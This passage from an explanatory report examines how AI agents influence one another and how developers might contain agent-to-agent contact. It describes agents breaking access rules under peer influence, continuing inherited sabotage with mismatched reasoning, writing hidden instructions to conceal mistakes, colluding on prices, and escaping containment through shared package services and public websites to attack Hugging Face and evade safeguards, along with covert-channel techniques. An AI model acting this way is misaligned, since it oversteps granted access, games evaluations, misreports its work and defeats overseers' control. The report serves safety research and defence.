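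The probability *p* can also change as the message travels. It falls when agents reword the message and lose the part that made it spread, but it can also rise. In runs of 20 hops, Papadopoulos and colleagues found altered versions of two of the action messages that infected more partners than the originals did. One version credited the text to a named agent, which made it look more legitimate. Nobody had designed these versions, which survived because they spread better.

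Agents infected by a message may lose it or have it removed, and may then catch it again. If a developer resets infected agents one at a time, those still infected can reinfect the clean ones, so the developer has to reset most of the infected agents at the same time.

### No successful spread on Moltbook

A post on Moltbook can reach thousands of agents, which makes *k* very large. If the growth condition alone determined whether messages spread, the site should have been full of self-propagating ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for them in a collection of 1.4 million posts dated up to March 18, 2026. They removed one long spam campaign, which halved the number of posts, then searched the rest for telltale phrases and had a model judge the results. About 2,000 posts by some 400 authors seemed to be attempts to start a self-propagating message.

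There were many similar posts, but in nearly every cluster a few accounts had written most of them. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at matching intervals and asked readers to copy their invitation into future posts. Some other agents did, but they stopped when the seven stopped, which suggests that they had all copied the invitation directly from the seven.

Crustafarianism, a mock religion for agents, came closest to being an exception. More of its posts came from independent agents, and activity continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. It also offered an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md, but fewer than ten posts containing the command came from anyone else. Some of the interest may have come from human owners who had heard about the religion elsewhere.

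This search started from open requests for readers to spread something, so it would miss ideas that spread without such requests. An idea that changed agents' private notes but not their posts would not appear in the data.

The researchers therefore also built a private copy of the site and tried to evolve posts that would spread there. Some posts infected the first reader, but none spread to a second. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts competed for their attention. Agents that did pass the message on tended to bury it in their own philosophical reflections. Even a very large audience won't make a post spread if *p* is close to zero at the second hop.

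One version did spread from one agent to another, in about 60% of attempts on Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Haiku 4.5. It asked the receiving agent to install a program, which then overwrote SOUL.md directly. This still required persuading the agent to install the program, but after that ordinary software did the copying.

### Imitation of peers

In the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in a message that peers were already doing it, and gave this as a reason to continue. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment the company later ran on this kind of influence. The results need independent confirmation because Check Point sells products that control what agents may do, and it did not name the "leading frontier model" it tested.

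The tested agent belonged to a finance team and had to write a report that required a file from a folder it had been told not to open. The right course was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers. The researchers had adjusted the scenario so that the agent broke the rule in roughly half of runs, which makes any influence easier to see. An agent that followed the rule more consistently might have been influenced less.

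The agent opened the restricted folder less often when teammates tried to persuade it to. It opened the folder in 33% of runs without persuasion, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when a teammate asked for a favour in return for earlier help.

By contrast, the agent broke the rule much more often when teammates first agreed to follow it and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to join them. In this main series, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammates changed their minds, 74% when four did, and 98% when eight did. A single reversal raised the rate to 48%, compared with the other series' baseline of 33%.

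Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, while someone who argues for breaking the rule from the start looks like someone applying pressure. In support of this, the teammates who insisted that the restriction had been lifted also claimed that several of them had already read the file, yet the agent became more obedient to the rule, so hearing that others had broken it was not enough to make the agent follow them.

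The agent did something its instructions plainly prohibited, whatever its reason, but it is less clear that it did so because it wanted to do what the group did. The few times it explained itself, it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted. Seeing eight colleagues change their minds might reasonably have made that message more believable. Running the test without the message would help to separate conformity from a mistaken inference.

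The agent never mentioned its teammates as a reason in more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. Someone who read only its log would find an unexplained violation or, worse, a misleading excuse. The researchers detected the teammates' influence only because they could rerun the same situation with different teammates.

Agents also tended to agree with each other in older experiments. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a test in which 50 agents were each randomly assigned one of two letters as an "opinion" and repeatedly saw everyone else's. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents always ended in complete agreement. But switching between meaningless letters has no downside for an agent, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent would break a rule to fit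 in.

Agents also pick up each other's language. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a few agents with fixed opinions shared a network with neutral ones, all running Llama 3.2. The neutral agents drifted towards the fixed opinions faster than a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicted, and their justifications moved even further than their opinions. A purchasing agent might likewise come back describing the market in the supplier's terms when its choices had changed only a little, so its wording alone would be a poor guide to how far the supplier had influenced it.

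### Influence that neither agent notices

Language models sometimes associate unrelated things. For example, a model told to love a particular number may become more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether such a preference could spread from agent to agent. They tried all thousand three-digit combinations on a single agent to find the numbers with the strongest effect. The number 613, for example, was linked to lions.

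The researchers then set up a chain of six agents and told the first to love the number and share this love with the next. Each agent wrote a message to its successor. Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent many times for its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the target animal, which were fewer than 1% of the total. The agents talked openly about the number, and only its connection with the animal was hidden.

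A conversation about any number can change which animals a model names, so the right baseline is a conversation about a random number. Relative to that baseline, the strongest lion-linked number made the first agent about 66 times as likely to name a lion, and the sixth agent about 6 times as likely. Averaged over ten lion-linked numbers, the effect fell from 20 times as likely at the first agent to twice as likely at the sixth. The effect at the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of ten animals. Weckbecker and colleagues also report increases of up to 437 times at the end of the chain, but their baseline for these is agents that had no conversation, and a random number would also have produced much of such an increase.

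A preference for lions is harmless, so the team also looked for numbers that affected how truthfully agents answered questions about common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, the last one got 73.8% right on average when the conversation started with a "deceitful" number and 74.2% when it started with a "truthful" one, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. The model got 78.7% right without any such conversation, so talking enthusiastically about any number lowered accuracy far more than the choice of number did.

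The experiments used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model. If the supplier's agents run a different model from the purchasing agent, a number that affects one may do nothing to the other. It's also unknown how strong the effect would be in a large current model doing a real task. The evidence for hidden influence through conversation is therefore much weaker than the evidence for copying, persuasion or imitation. But if hidden influence did occur, filtering out harmful requests or rewording every message wouldn't reliably stop it, because the messages contain no harmful request and the effect survives rewording.

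Hidden influence may matter more when a developer trains a model on agents' transcripts, the slower route into the weights described at the start. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model trained on another model's paraphrases of ordinary text can acquire the other model's leaning. This happened even when a keyword search found no sign of the leaning in the text, and even when the text expressed the opposite view. A developer who wants to reuse transcripts from outside contact would have to filter them and also test the newly trained model's behaviour.

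## Does outside contact endanger the developer's own systems?

Most experiments so far end once one agent has changed another. The harm to the developer depends on what the changed agent can access after it returns and how many internal agents change with it. In the Redwood Research post on misalignment that spreads during deployment, Alex Mallen argues that a few rare episodes could eventually turn many of an AI company's agents against it. He fears "consistent adversarial misalignment", in which an AI works against its developer across most of its tasks.

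The argument has five steps, some much better supported than others. Tests before release cover only a few of the situations an AI will meet. Some of the rare situations they miss can give it a dangerous goal. Text that agents share can carry that goal to other agents. Ambitious, long-term goals spread best, because agents that hold them have a reason to pass them on. Finally, agents inside an AI company have enough access to do serious harm in pursuit of such a goal.

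### What tests before release miss

Suppose that one session in 100,000 puts an agent in a situation that gives it a dangerous goal. A developer that tests 10,000 sessions before release has about a 90% chance of not seeing this happen. If the agent then runs a million sessions after release, it will happen about ten times.

This calculation assumes that test sessions resemble real ones, which makes the tests look more reliable than they are. Mallen suggests that an AI might consider ambitious strategies only when it is clearly working in the real world, where it could gain more computing power and influence people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep examining models after release because some bad behaviour may appear only in environments unlike those used in training. It also cites a finding that, during the training of o3, an older OpenAI model,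 the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%.

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Mallen, 2025) explains a further difficulty, which comes from persistent memory. A developer can test the model with an artificial memory as large as a real one, but can't reproduce the long chain of sessions that would have determined which records survived.

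Developers can answer that their earlier models passed similar tests and then caused no trouble of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, makes a version of this argument, saying that Anthropic would expect to have seen warning signs if earlier models had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals. Anthropic now gives the argument less weight because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than previous releases.

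Mallen finds the same argument somewhat reasonable for spread, as long as past deployments resemble the next one. But he expects spread to become possible because models get better at planning, hacking and hiding, so a clean record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. He also doubts that the record is clean across the industry. xAI's chatbot Grok for a time called itself MechaHitler on X, which Mallen attributes to a character trait that spread during deployment.

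Mallen's scenario also requires less of the AI, which has nothing to hide until after release. In the better-known scenario, a model becomes misaligned during training and would have to deceive its testers for months.

### Whether a rare situation can change an agent's goals

Mallen gives the example of an AI that dislikes some aspect of how its company treats AIs. Most of the time it only replaces meaningless filler in its own processing with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note that makes later sessions care more about AI welfare. Over many sessions, this concern might grow strong enough for the AI to secretly corrupt the training data of future models.

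The nearest experimental evidence covers only the later part of this process. When Das and colleagues gave agents values but no explicit goal, later sessions took the bad action between 4% of the time (Mistral Medium) and 62% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro). So an agent can work out a harmful goal from values alone and pass it on, though the experimenters had picked these values for that purpose. The earlier part appears in a fictional scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped to write, in which agents drift into misalignment as their memories grow and each correction works a little less well than the last. The scenario describes the worry clearly but is not experimental evidence for it.

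Anthropic accepts that training may leave behind misaligned behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. It sees no reason to expect this behaviour to be strategic, hidden or consistent across contexts, so it doesn't expect significant harm at current capability levels. The main exception would be a context that both triggers a bad action and offers a good opportunity for one, which Anthropic considers rare but possible. This view is reasonable for one agent in one session, but Mallen's next two steps concern how an inconsistent goal might become consistent by passing through shared text.

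In the discussion under Mallen's 2025 article, a commenter argued that a memory file is very unlikely to make an AI seek power if training has not, because training selects behaviour much more intensely than the choice of which memories to keep. The commenter also doubted that even a hostile search could find a text that would turn the models of the time into schemers. The reply was that agents at work have more reason to think ahead than models in training. Almost nothing a model does in training has effects beyond the current exercise, while an agent on a long project will see its work continue and may try to protect it.

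Papadopoulos and colleagues have since run roughly this kind of search, and their results partly support both sides. The search did produce converts to AI supremacy, but they were openly zealous, unlike the patient, hidden plotters Mallen has in mind.

### How a goal reaches other agents

Agents might pass on a goal by leaving traces of it in shared code, or by posting on the internet where other agents will read it. Mallen thinks they could do this without intending to, since a model may continue a pattern it finds in its context. The more dramatic route is a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI starts unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers. The copies could then edit other agents' instructions and memory files, or tamper with the servers that run the model.

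The less dramatic routes have already appeared in practice. Das and colleagues cite September 2026 reports in which OpenAI described its models writing unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries. Some of these instructions told the model to conceal mistakes. No outsider was involved, and the model received the instructions as part of its own history when the session continued.

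Nearly all of these routes leave a record, because a goal has to pass through a file, a message or a summary that the developer could read. But reading everything takes substantial resources, and some of it may be confidential. Developers also overlook unintended channels. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined public software for evaluating agents, where each run is supposed to be independent. Some runs shared a network by default, some used the same accounts on the same test website, and in one case a run could overwrite another's results. The audit found opportunities for contact but did not measure how often agents use them.

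Das and colleagues removed the most obvious channel between sessions, the memory tool, along with every mention of memory, but let ordinary files persist. The first agent still wrote its goal to a file in 74% of sessions, under names such as STANDING_PRACTICE.md. A later agent picked up the goal and acted on it in 11% of runs, compared with 71% when the same agents had memory. Most of the failures occurred because the later agent never opened the file. Models differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped passing on goals altogether, while Gemini 3.6 Flash continued in all but one of the scenarios where it had done so with memory.

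Removing memory therefore helped a great deal, mainly because the harness no longer showed the note to the next agent. It would help less in a company whose agents routinely read each other's handover files.

### Which goals last

An agent with an ambitious long-term goal gains helpers when other agents share that goal, whereas an agent that wants only a good score on its current task gains nothing when others want the same. Mallen calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" and considers this the main reason to worry about their spread. Anderson extends the idea to groups, arguing that agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help and so to recruit others. If a developer keeps breaking up such groups, Anderson argues, the most persistent and secretive groups will remain.

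The commenter on Mallen's earlier article expected the opposite. A memory that helps with every task gets many chances to prove useful and be copied, while one that helps only after six months has had hardly any. The commenter therefore expected short-sighted habits to crowd out long-term plans, so that agents would spread sloppy work and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) well before they spread a desire for power. Mallen replied that an agent's short-sighted drives may not include any interest in spreading. The first goal that agents deliberately spread through shared memory might then be a long-term one, and it might last because the agents that hold it try to preserve it. He added that he held this view only weakly.

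The evidence so far favours the commenter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to an evaluation, and Anderson notes that they kept to this unambitious goal throughout. Experiments have also measured only a limited spread of ideologies, as the previous section described. Anderson suggests that researchers may not yet know how to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread among agents. That is a fair criticism of the experiments, but the idea that ambitious goals are sticky is still only plausible, and nobody has tested it well.

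### What internal access adds

Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily for its own research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model can't manage access controls, but it has the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions the company considers, such as planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on limited access to rule out any of them. An ordinary company's agents can't retrain a leading model, but they may well hold the company's passwords and customer data.

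For now, AI agents' poor planning is probably a stronger protection than their limited access. Mallen agrees that current AIs are too unreliable, and too weak at stealth and long-term planning, for his scenario to be likely yet. The premature attempts in Das and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Mallen expects this protection to disappear soon, and companies to give agents more shared memory over the same period.

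An outsider who wants a company's passwords has a simpler method than spreading a goal among its agents. Das and colleagues cite earlier work in which text planted through a single untrusted tool call lay dormant in memory and later took effect in 85% to 100% of attempts on leading models. Because that attack needs only one agent and one bad action, a developer with limited time should deal with it first.

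Mallen's argument doesn't depend on an attacker, though, and some defences against attackers do little against an agent's own bad notes. Many of these defences check where a memory came from, so they would accept a bad note that a trusted agent wrote during authorised work.

### What follows for an agent that has been outside

Keeping agents away from outsiders would not remove the risk that Mallen describes, because an agent that works only inside the company could also encounter a strange task, acquire a bad goal and write it down. But outside contact makes some steps in that process easier. The developer no longer chooses the situations its agent encounters, and a hostile outsider can choose them for their effect on the agent. A supplier whose agents negotiate with thousands of customers can observe how purchasing agents react to far more approaches than any one customer would test.

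The goal can then get inside when the agent returns, through state such as the purchasing agent's memory file. It can cause harm without being ambitious or spreading beyond one session. A note that leads the morning session to skip a security check is enough. The experiments on memory directly support this modest version of the argument, but it is still speculation that a hidden long-term goal could take over most of a company's agents. A developer who doubts that this could happen still has good reason to inspect what the agent brings back.

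### Many agents failing at once

Anderson separately argues that a large group of copies of the same model could start misbehaving quite suddenly, even without a lasting hidden goal. Copies tend to react to the same text in the same way, so if one starts to misbehave in a particular context, others in that context are likely to follow.

He describes two ways this could happen. Agents may influence each other directly, as in the experiments on persuasion and imitation, or they may all read the same thing. AI companies often keep most of their code in a single repository that many agents work in. One file there could cause the same failure in all of them, even if they never exchanged a message.

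Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it, and each fails in 1% of cases. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in one case in 10,000. If the same sentence in a shared file causes both failures, both could fail in as many as one case in 100, and the review would add almost nothing. Anderson therefore recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different family. In the purchasing example, the returned notes would be most dangerous in a file that every internal agent loads, including the reviewers.

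It is uncertain how strongly such failures are correlated. OpenAI believes that training its models to work under a coordinating agent taught them to defer to other agents, and that this contributed to the Hugging Face attack. If so, models trained differently might defer to each other less. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those evaluations and used models with weakened refusals, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary deployments.

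Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than a conspiracy of agents waiting for a signal. But an agent can do serious damage in a single afternoon without having a goal that lasts until the next morning, so a developer who argues that its model is safe because it has no coherent hidden goals has not addressed these failures.

### Continuation tests

Continuation tests put a model in roughly the same position as the morning session, which may take over work that has already gone wrong. Ordinary tests start with a clean context, so they don't cover this.

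Jordan Taylor built a small version that tests a single step. A program generates a transcript in which an agent misbehaves, cuts it off just after the misconduct becomes visible, and presents it to the tested model as its own history. The model then writes the next step, and the test records whether it continues the misconduct and whether it reports what has happened. This takes little compute, but a model that continues for one step might have corrected itself at the next.

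The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lets the model work for longer. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) describes 297 scenarios in which the tested model works alone as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios vary in the research's purpose and method, and in whether the research threatens the tested model's own continued operation. In one set of tests the model starts afresh, and in the other it inherits a history that a separate model generated, in which an agent has begun to sabotage the research. UK AISI cuts these histories off at various points and checks whether the tested model exposes and corrects the sabotage or actively continues it.

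None of the four Claude models tested began any sabotage of its own accord. With an inherited history, the results differed:

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

A developer who tested only clean sessions would have given all four models the same perfect score. Mythos Preview was also more deceptive when it continued the sabotage, and UK AISI doesn't know why. When the inherited history included reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning and the work it presented didn't match 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

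If twenty sessions inherited the same bad history and each had an independent 7% chance of continuing the sabotage, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one would continue it. If their failures were linked in the way Anderson describes, that chance would be lower, but several would be likely to fail together.

These rates may not carry over to real work. Real agents may never encounter such histories, and all four models, when asked, could reliably tell UK AISI's scenarios from real deployments. The tasks probably gave the tests away, rather than the software around the model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a round-up of research papers, reports an earlier study in which models could barely distinguish transcripts made with this software from real coding sessions. Suspicious-looking tasks are harder to fix than the software, because a test of sabotage has to include something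 worth sabotaging.

Researchers working with UK AISI have announced a broader test for autumn 2026. They plan to cover inherited transcripts, compaction summaries, memory files, shared code, web pages and messages between agents. The versions with summaries and memory files should be the most informative about returning agents, since a new session often receives only those.

### Spread in developers' risk reports

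Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is very low, but higher than for its earlier models. Section 5.5.3 covers what limits how complex plans and context-dependent misalignment could propagate. Mallen finds the section's analysis largely good, and says it relies heavily on the model's limited skill at secret planning. Anthropic writes there that getting around its monitoring "seems beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence usually displayed by Mythos Preview".

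Mallen agrees with this for Mythos Preview, but he objects that the report's later conclusions never refer back to the section. The report assesses six specific pathways to harm, and none of them is the spread of misalignment from one instance to another. The closest is a lasting rogue deployment, but misalignment can spread without one. He proposes adding a pathway for spread and asking in the overall assessment whether the model's motives will stay the same throughout its deployment.

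Mallen also anticipates a defence that Anthropic might use once its models plan better. The defence is that an AI that becomes misaligned by accident doesn't choose when this happens, so its first attempts to spread should come at bad times and get caught. Mallen replies that a misaligned AI without a good opportunity might not try at all, in which case most attempts would happen in the situations where they are most likely to succeed.

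Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Anderson writes that the report acknowledges the risks of context-dependent misalignment and that its assessment of present risk seems broadly reasonable. But he thinks it underestimates the chance of a great many agents failing together in critical work, and he expects many of its arguments to weaken as models improve and companies train more agents in groups.

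When Mallen compared other developers' reports in spring 2026, he found none that discussed spread during deployment. Meta came closest, with an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of its Muse Spark model. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 contained useful evidence, including on monitoring, but no substantive analysis of that risk. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 and xAI's on Grok 4.1 also had no such analysis, though Google DeepMind had acknowledged a related concern, "goal drift", in a separate safety paper. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the comparison may not describe their current practice.

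## Containing contact between agents

A developer contains contact between agents by controlling every channel between them. A channel is any resource through which one agent can affect what another reads. Messages are the most obvious kind, but agents can also reach each other through a shared folder, a common login, a website that both can edit, or a server's record of past requests. In several incidents in 2026, developers had blocked every channel they thought of, and the agents found another.

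### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) illustrates the difficulty with a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the data won't reach the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later, or hide it in the bill, which the owner is supposed to receive. It could also open and close a file in a pattern that a second program detects by repeatedly trying to open the same file and noting when it fails. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because file locks were not designed to carry information.

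Agents can exchange information through intended channels, which the developer provides for that purpose, or through unintended ones, which exist for another purpose. A message tool is an intended channel, while a server that distributes software is an unintended one if agents can leave traces on it for each other. An intended channel isn't automatically safe, as Lampson's bill shows.

Lampson's customer worried only about data leaking out, but a developer whose agent deals with outsiders also has to worry about incoming text, because it can change the agent.

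Lampson also proposed that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that program too. This rule matters for agents because an agent in a sealed environment usually relies on outside services to install software, fetch web pages or store files. The developer therefore has to contain each of those services, along with anything the service can reach.

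Even a channel limited to numbers can carry a message. A price between zero and $99,999.99, given to the cent, can take ten million values, enough to encode almost five letters. A thousand such quotes could carry nearly 5,000 letters, or about two pages. If prices have to be multiples of $100, each one can encode only two letters. The reader has to know the code, though, so a supplier could hardly use it to persuade a stranger's agent.

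Copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so they might leave and look for messages in the same places without having agreed on them beforehand. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a programming project in which 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work in the code, the same name.

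In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through the public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion, though copies of one model with identical costs might arrive at the same price independently. The developer couldn't have closed that channel, because the sellers needed the list to do business.

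### Four arrangements

The purchasing agent is safest with no supplier contact. No supplier's text can then change it, and it can't tell a supplier anything. But a person has to do the negotiating, and the company loses whatever it hoped to gain from the agent.

Keeping even a company's own agents apart can reduce what they find. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Running Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 while processing about a quarter as much text. Roughly half of the group's finds were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the main loss from isolation was in coverage. Some of that loss came from the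 fixed assignments and might disappear if independent agents could choose where to look.

A developer can instead let the purchasing agent and the supplier's agents meet on a machine with no route to the company's systems, then delete the machine afterwards. During the negotiation, this stops an outsider from using the agent to reach the company's code and stops the agent from passing anything to the company's other agents. It doesn't stop the supplier from persuading the agent or planting a false fact in its notes. The supplier also has to agree to use that machine, and the purchasing agent may negotiate badly without internal information, such as which servers the software has to monitor.

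A relay is a program that sits between the agents so that they never connect directly. It passes on only the kinds of message that the developer allows, and keeps a copy of each. For the purchasing agent, the relay might accept a form with a price, a delivery date, a choice of licence and 500 characters of free text, and stop after 20 messages. This blocks attached files, links and contact with third parties. It also limits repetition, which helped ideologies spread in the coding-team experiment. But a relay delays negotiations and rejects unusual offers that may be good, and an outside agent could still make a false claim about a security review in 500 characters.

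The relay's log is useful only if the agents can't alter it. During the July attack on Hugging Face, agents developed ways to make the record of a tool call differ from what had run. The agents used these methods in about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined, though only in small tests.

Open contact means the agent uses the internet directly and talks to anyone it finds. This is the easiest option to set up and the most flexible, but it prevents almost nothing, so the developer depends on the agent's judgement and on noticing trouble afterwards.

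Restricting contact too tightly can also make the agent easier to deceive. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62%. An agent that can talk to only one supplier has no overlapping reports to compare. For the purchasing agent, three separate relays to three suppliers may be safer than one relay to a single supplier, as long as the suppliers' agents can't use the relays to reach each other.

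How much a developer can enforce depends on who runs the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes situations where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and where agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The developer can enforce fewer controls in each successive situation. The purchasing company can put its own agent behind a relay in all three, but it can impose requirements on the supplier's agent only if both companies have agreed to rules, for instance by joining the same marketplace.

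### The message board inside OpenAI

OpenAI ran the cybersecurity evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack in an environment it meant to be isolated. Each agent worked in its own container, a walled-off area of a computer, with no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI provided an internal package service that held copies of public software and was in effect a relay between the agents and the public software sites. But many agents shared the service and a single login, and the service was not built to keep its users apart.

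OpenAI traces the trouble to early May. An agent in a training run had a task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and while trying to get them it happened to write a file to the package service. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. At this stage they were using the login OpenAI had given them and didn't need to break into anything.

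OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw some of the message-board activity around May 26. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents overloaded the service and caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI then took the service offline, removed the shared login from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

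The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day. This time they put their messages in the names of folders on the service instead of in files. Some of these agents ran a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks the earlier board was active. OpenAI had closed one way of using the channel, but the agents still shared a service where each could leave something the others could see.

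*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that ordinary permission to install software was enough for an agent to post on the board. An agent could also see which packages other agents had requested, so it could tell that other agents were present before any agent sent a message.

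More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share used the board. The agents that did were strongly influenced by it or already inclined to cheat. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

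The agents had mostly come to the board because they were stuck. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the evaluation's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. A developer could therefore reduce agents' motive to break containment by checking that tasks are possible and giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck.

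Contact also let the agents do things they probably couldn't have done alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through others. A relay that counted messages would have made such a coordinator easy to spot.

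OpenAI believes that its models learned to seek out communication channels partly through training with an official collaboration tool, which lets an agent delegate work to a few others. Providing an intended channel may therefore teach agents to look for unintended ones when it is missing. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, became much more common.

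Material on a shared service can also outlast the agents that put it there. On July 19, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require any two of the agents to run at the same time, so separating concurrent agents would not have been enough.

### What the missing safeguards limit

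Anderson points out that the agents' monitoring was disabled and their refusals were weakened. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so the number of agents that joined the attack can't be used to estimate how many would join in an ordinary product.

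In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with a production harness and instructions. It also says that its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims come from the company that had the incident, and the second depends on hindsight. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover this. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and their data lacked a small part of the communication.

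The missing safeguards matter less to the design of the environment. A production monitor might have noticed the board sooner, but the package service would still have connected the agents. Some monitoring was also running, and it produced network alerts on June 27 and July 5. The June alert led responders to the message board, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand what it meant. Someone at the developer has to know in advance which contacts between agents are forbidden and have the authority to stop a run when one occurs.

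### Public websites as meeting places

Other OpenAI agents met on DseWiki, a small German wiki for programmers. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, September 4) reported that agents had been using it as a bulletin board since May. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reported more than 15,000 edits, or about 250 a day. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reported 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months and described how the agents worked to keep a moderator from removing their posts.

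The agents' notes included methods for evading OpenAI's safeguards. The Next Web reported that nobody noticed until late August, so presumably the moderator took the posts for ordinary spam. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report. A developer that watches only its own systems can easily miss such a channel, and the site's owners cannot tell whose agents are posting.

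The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found the posts and kept looking for others. On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. The researchers believe these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents were allowed to use the web. They could therefore find a place to meet without escaping containment.

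The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. Each agent ran in a virtual machine isolated from the institute's other systems. The institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters and had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so the total is weak evidence of how often agents in general would behave this way. In the most serious action, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

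The agents also found each other through GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. One left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents used them. The Record, a security news site, reports that an agent also wrote rules in a shared repository, asking the others to post any solutions they found and explaining how to avoid using up their shared request limit. That limit was also a channel in Lampson's sense, because each agent's requests affected what the others could do.

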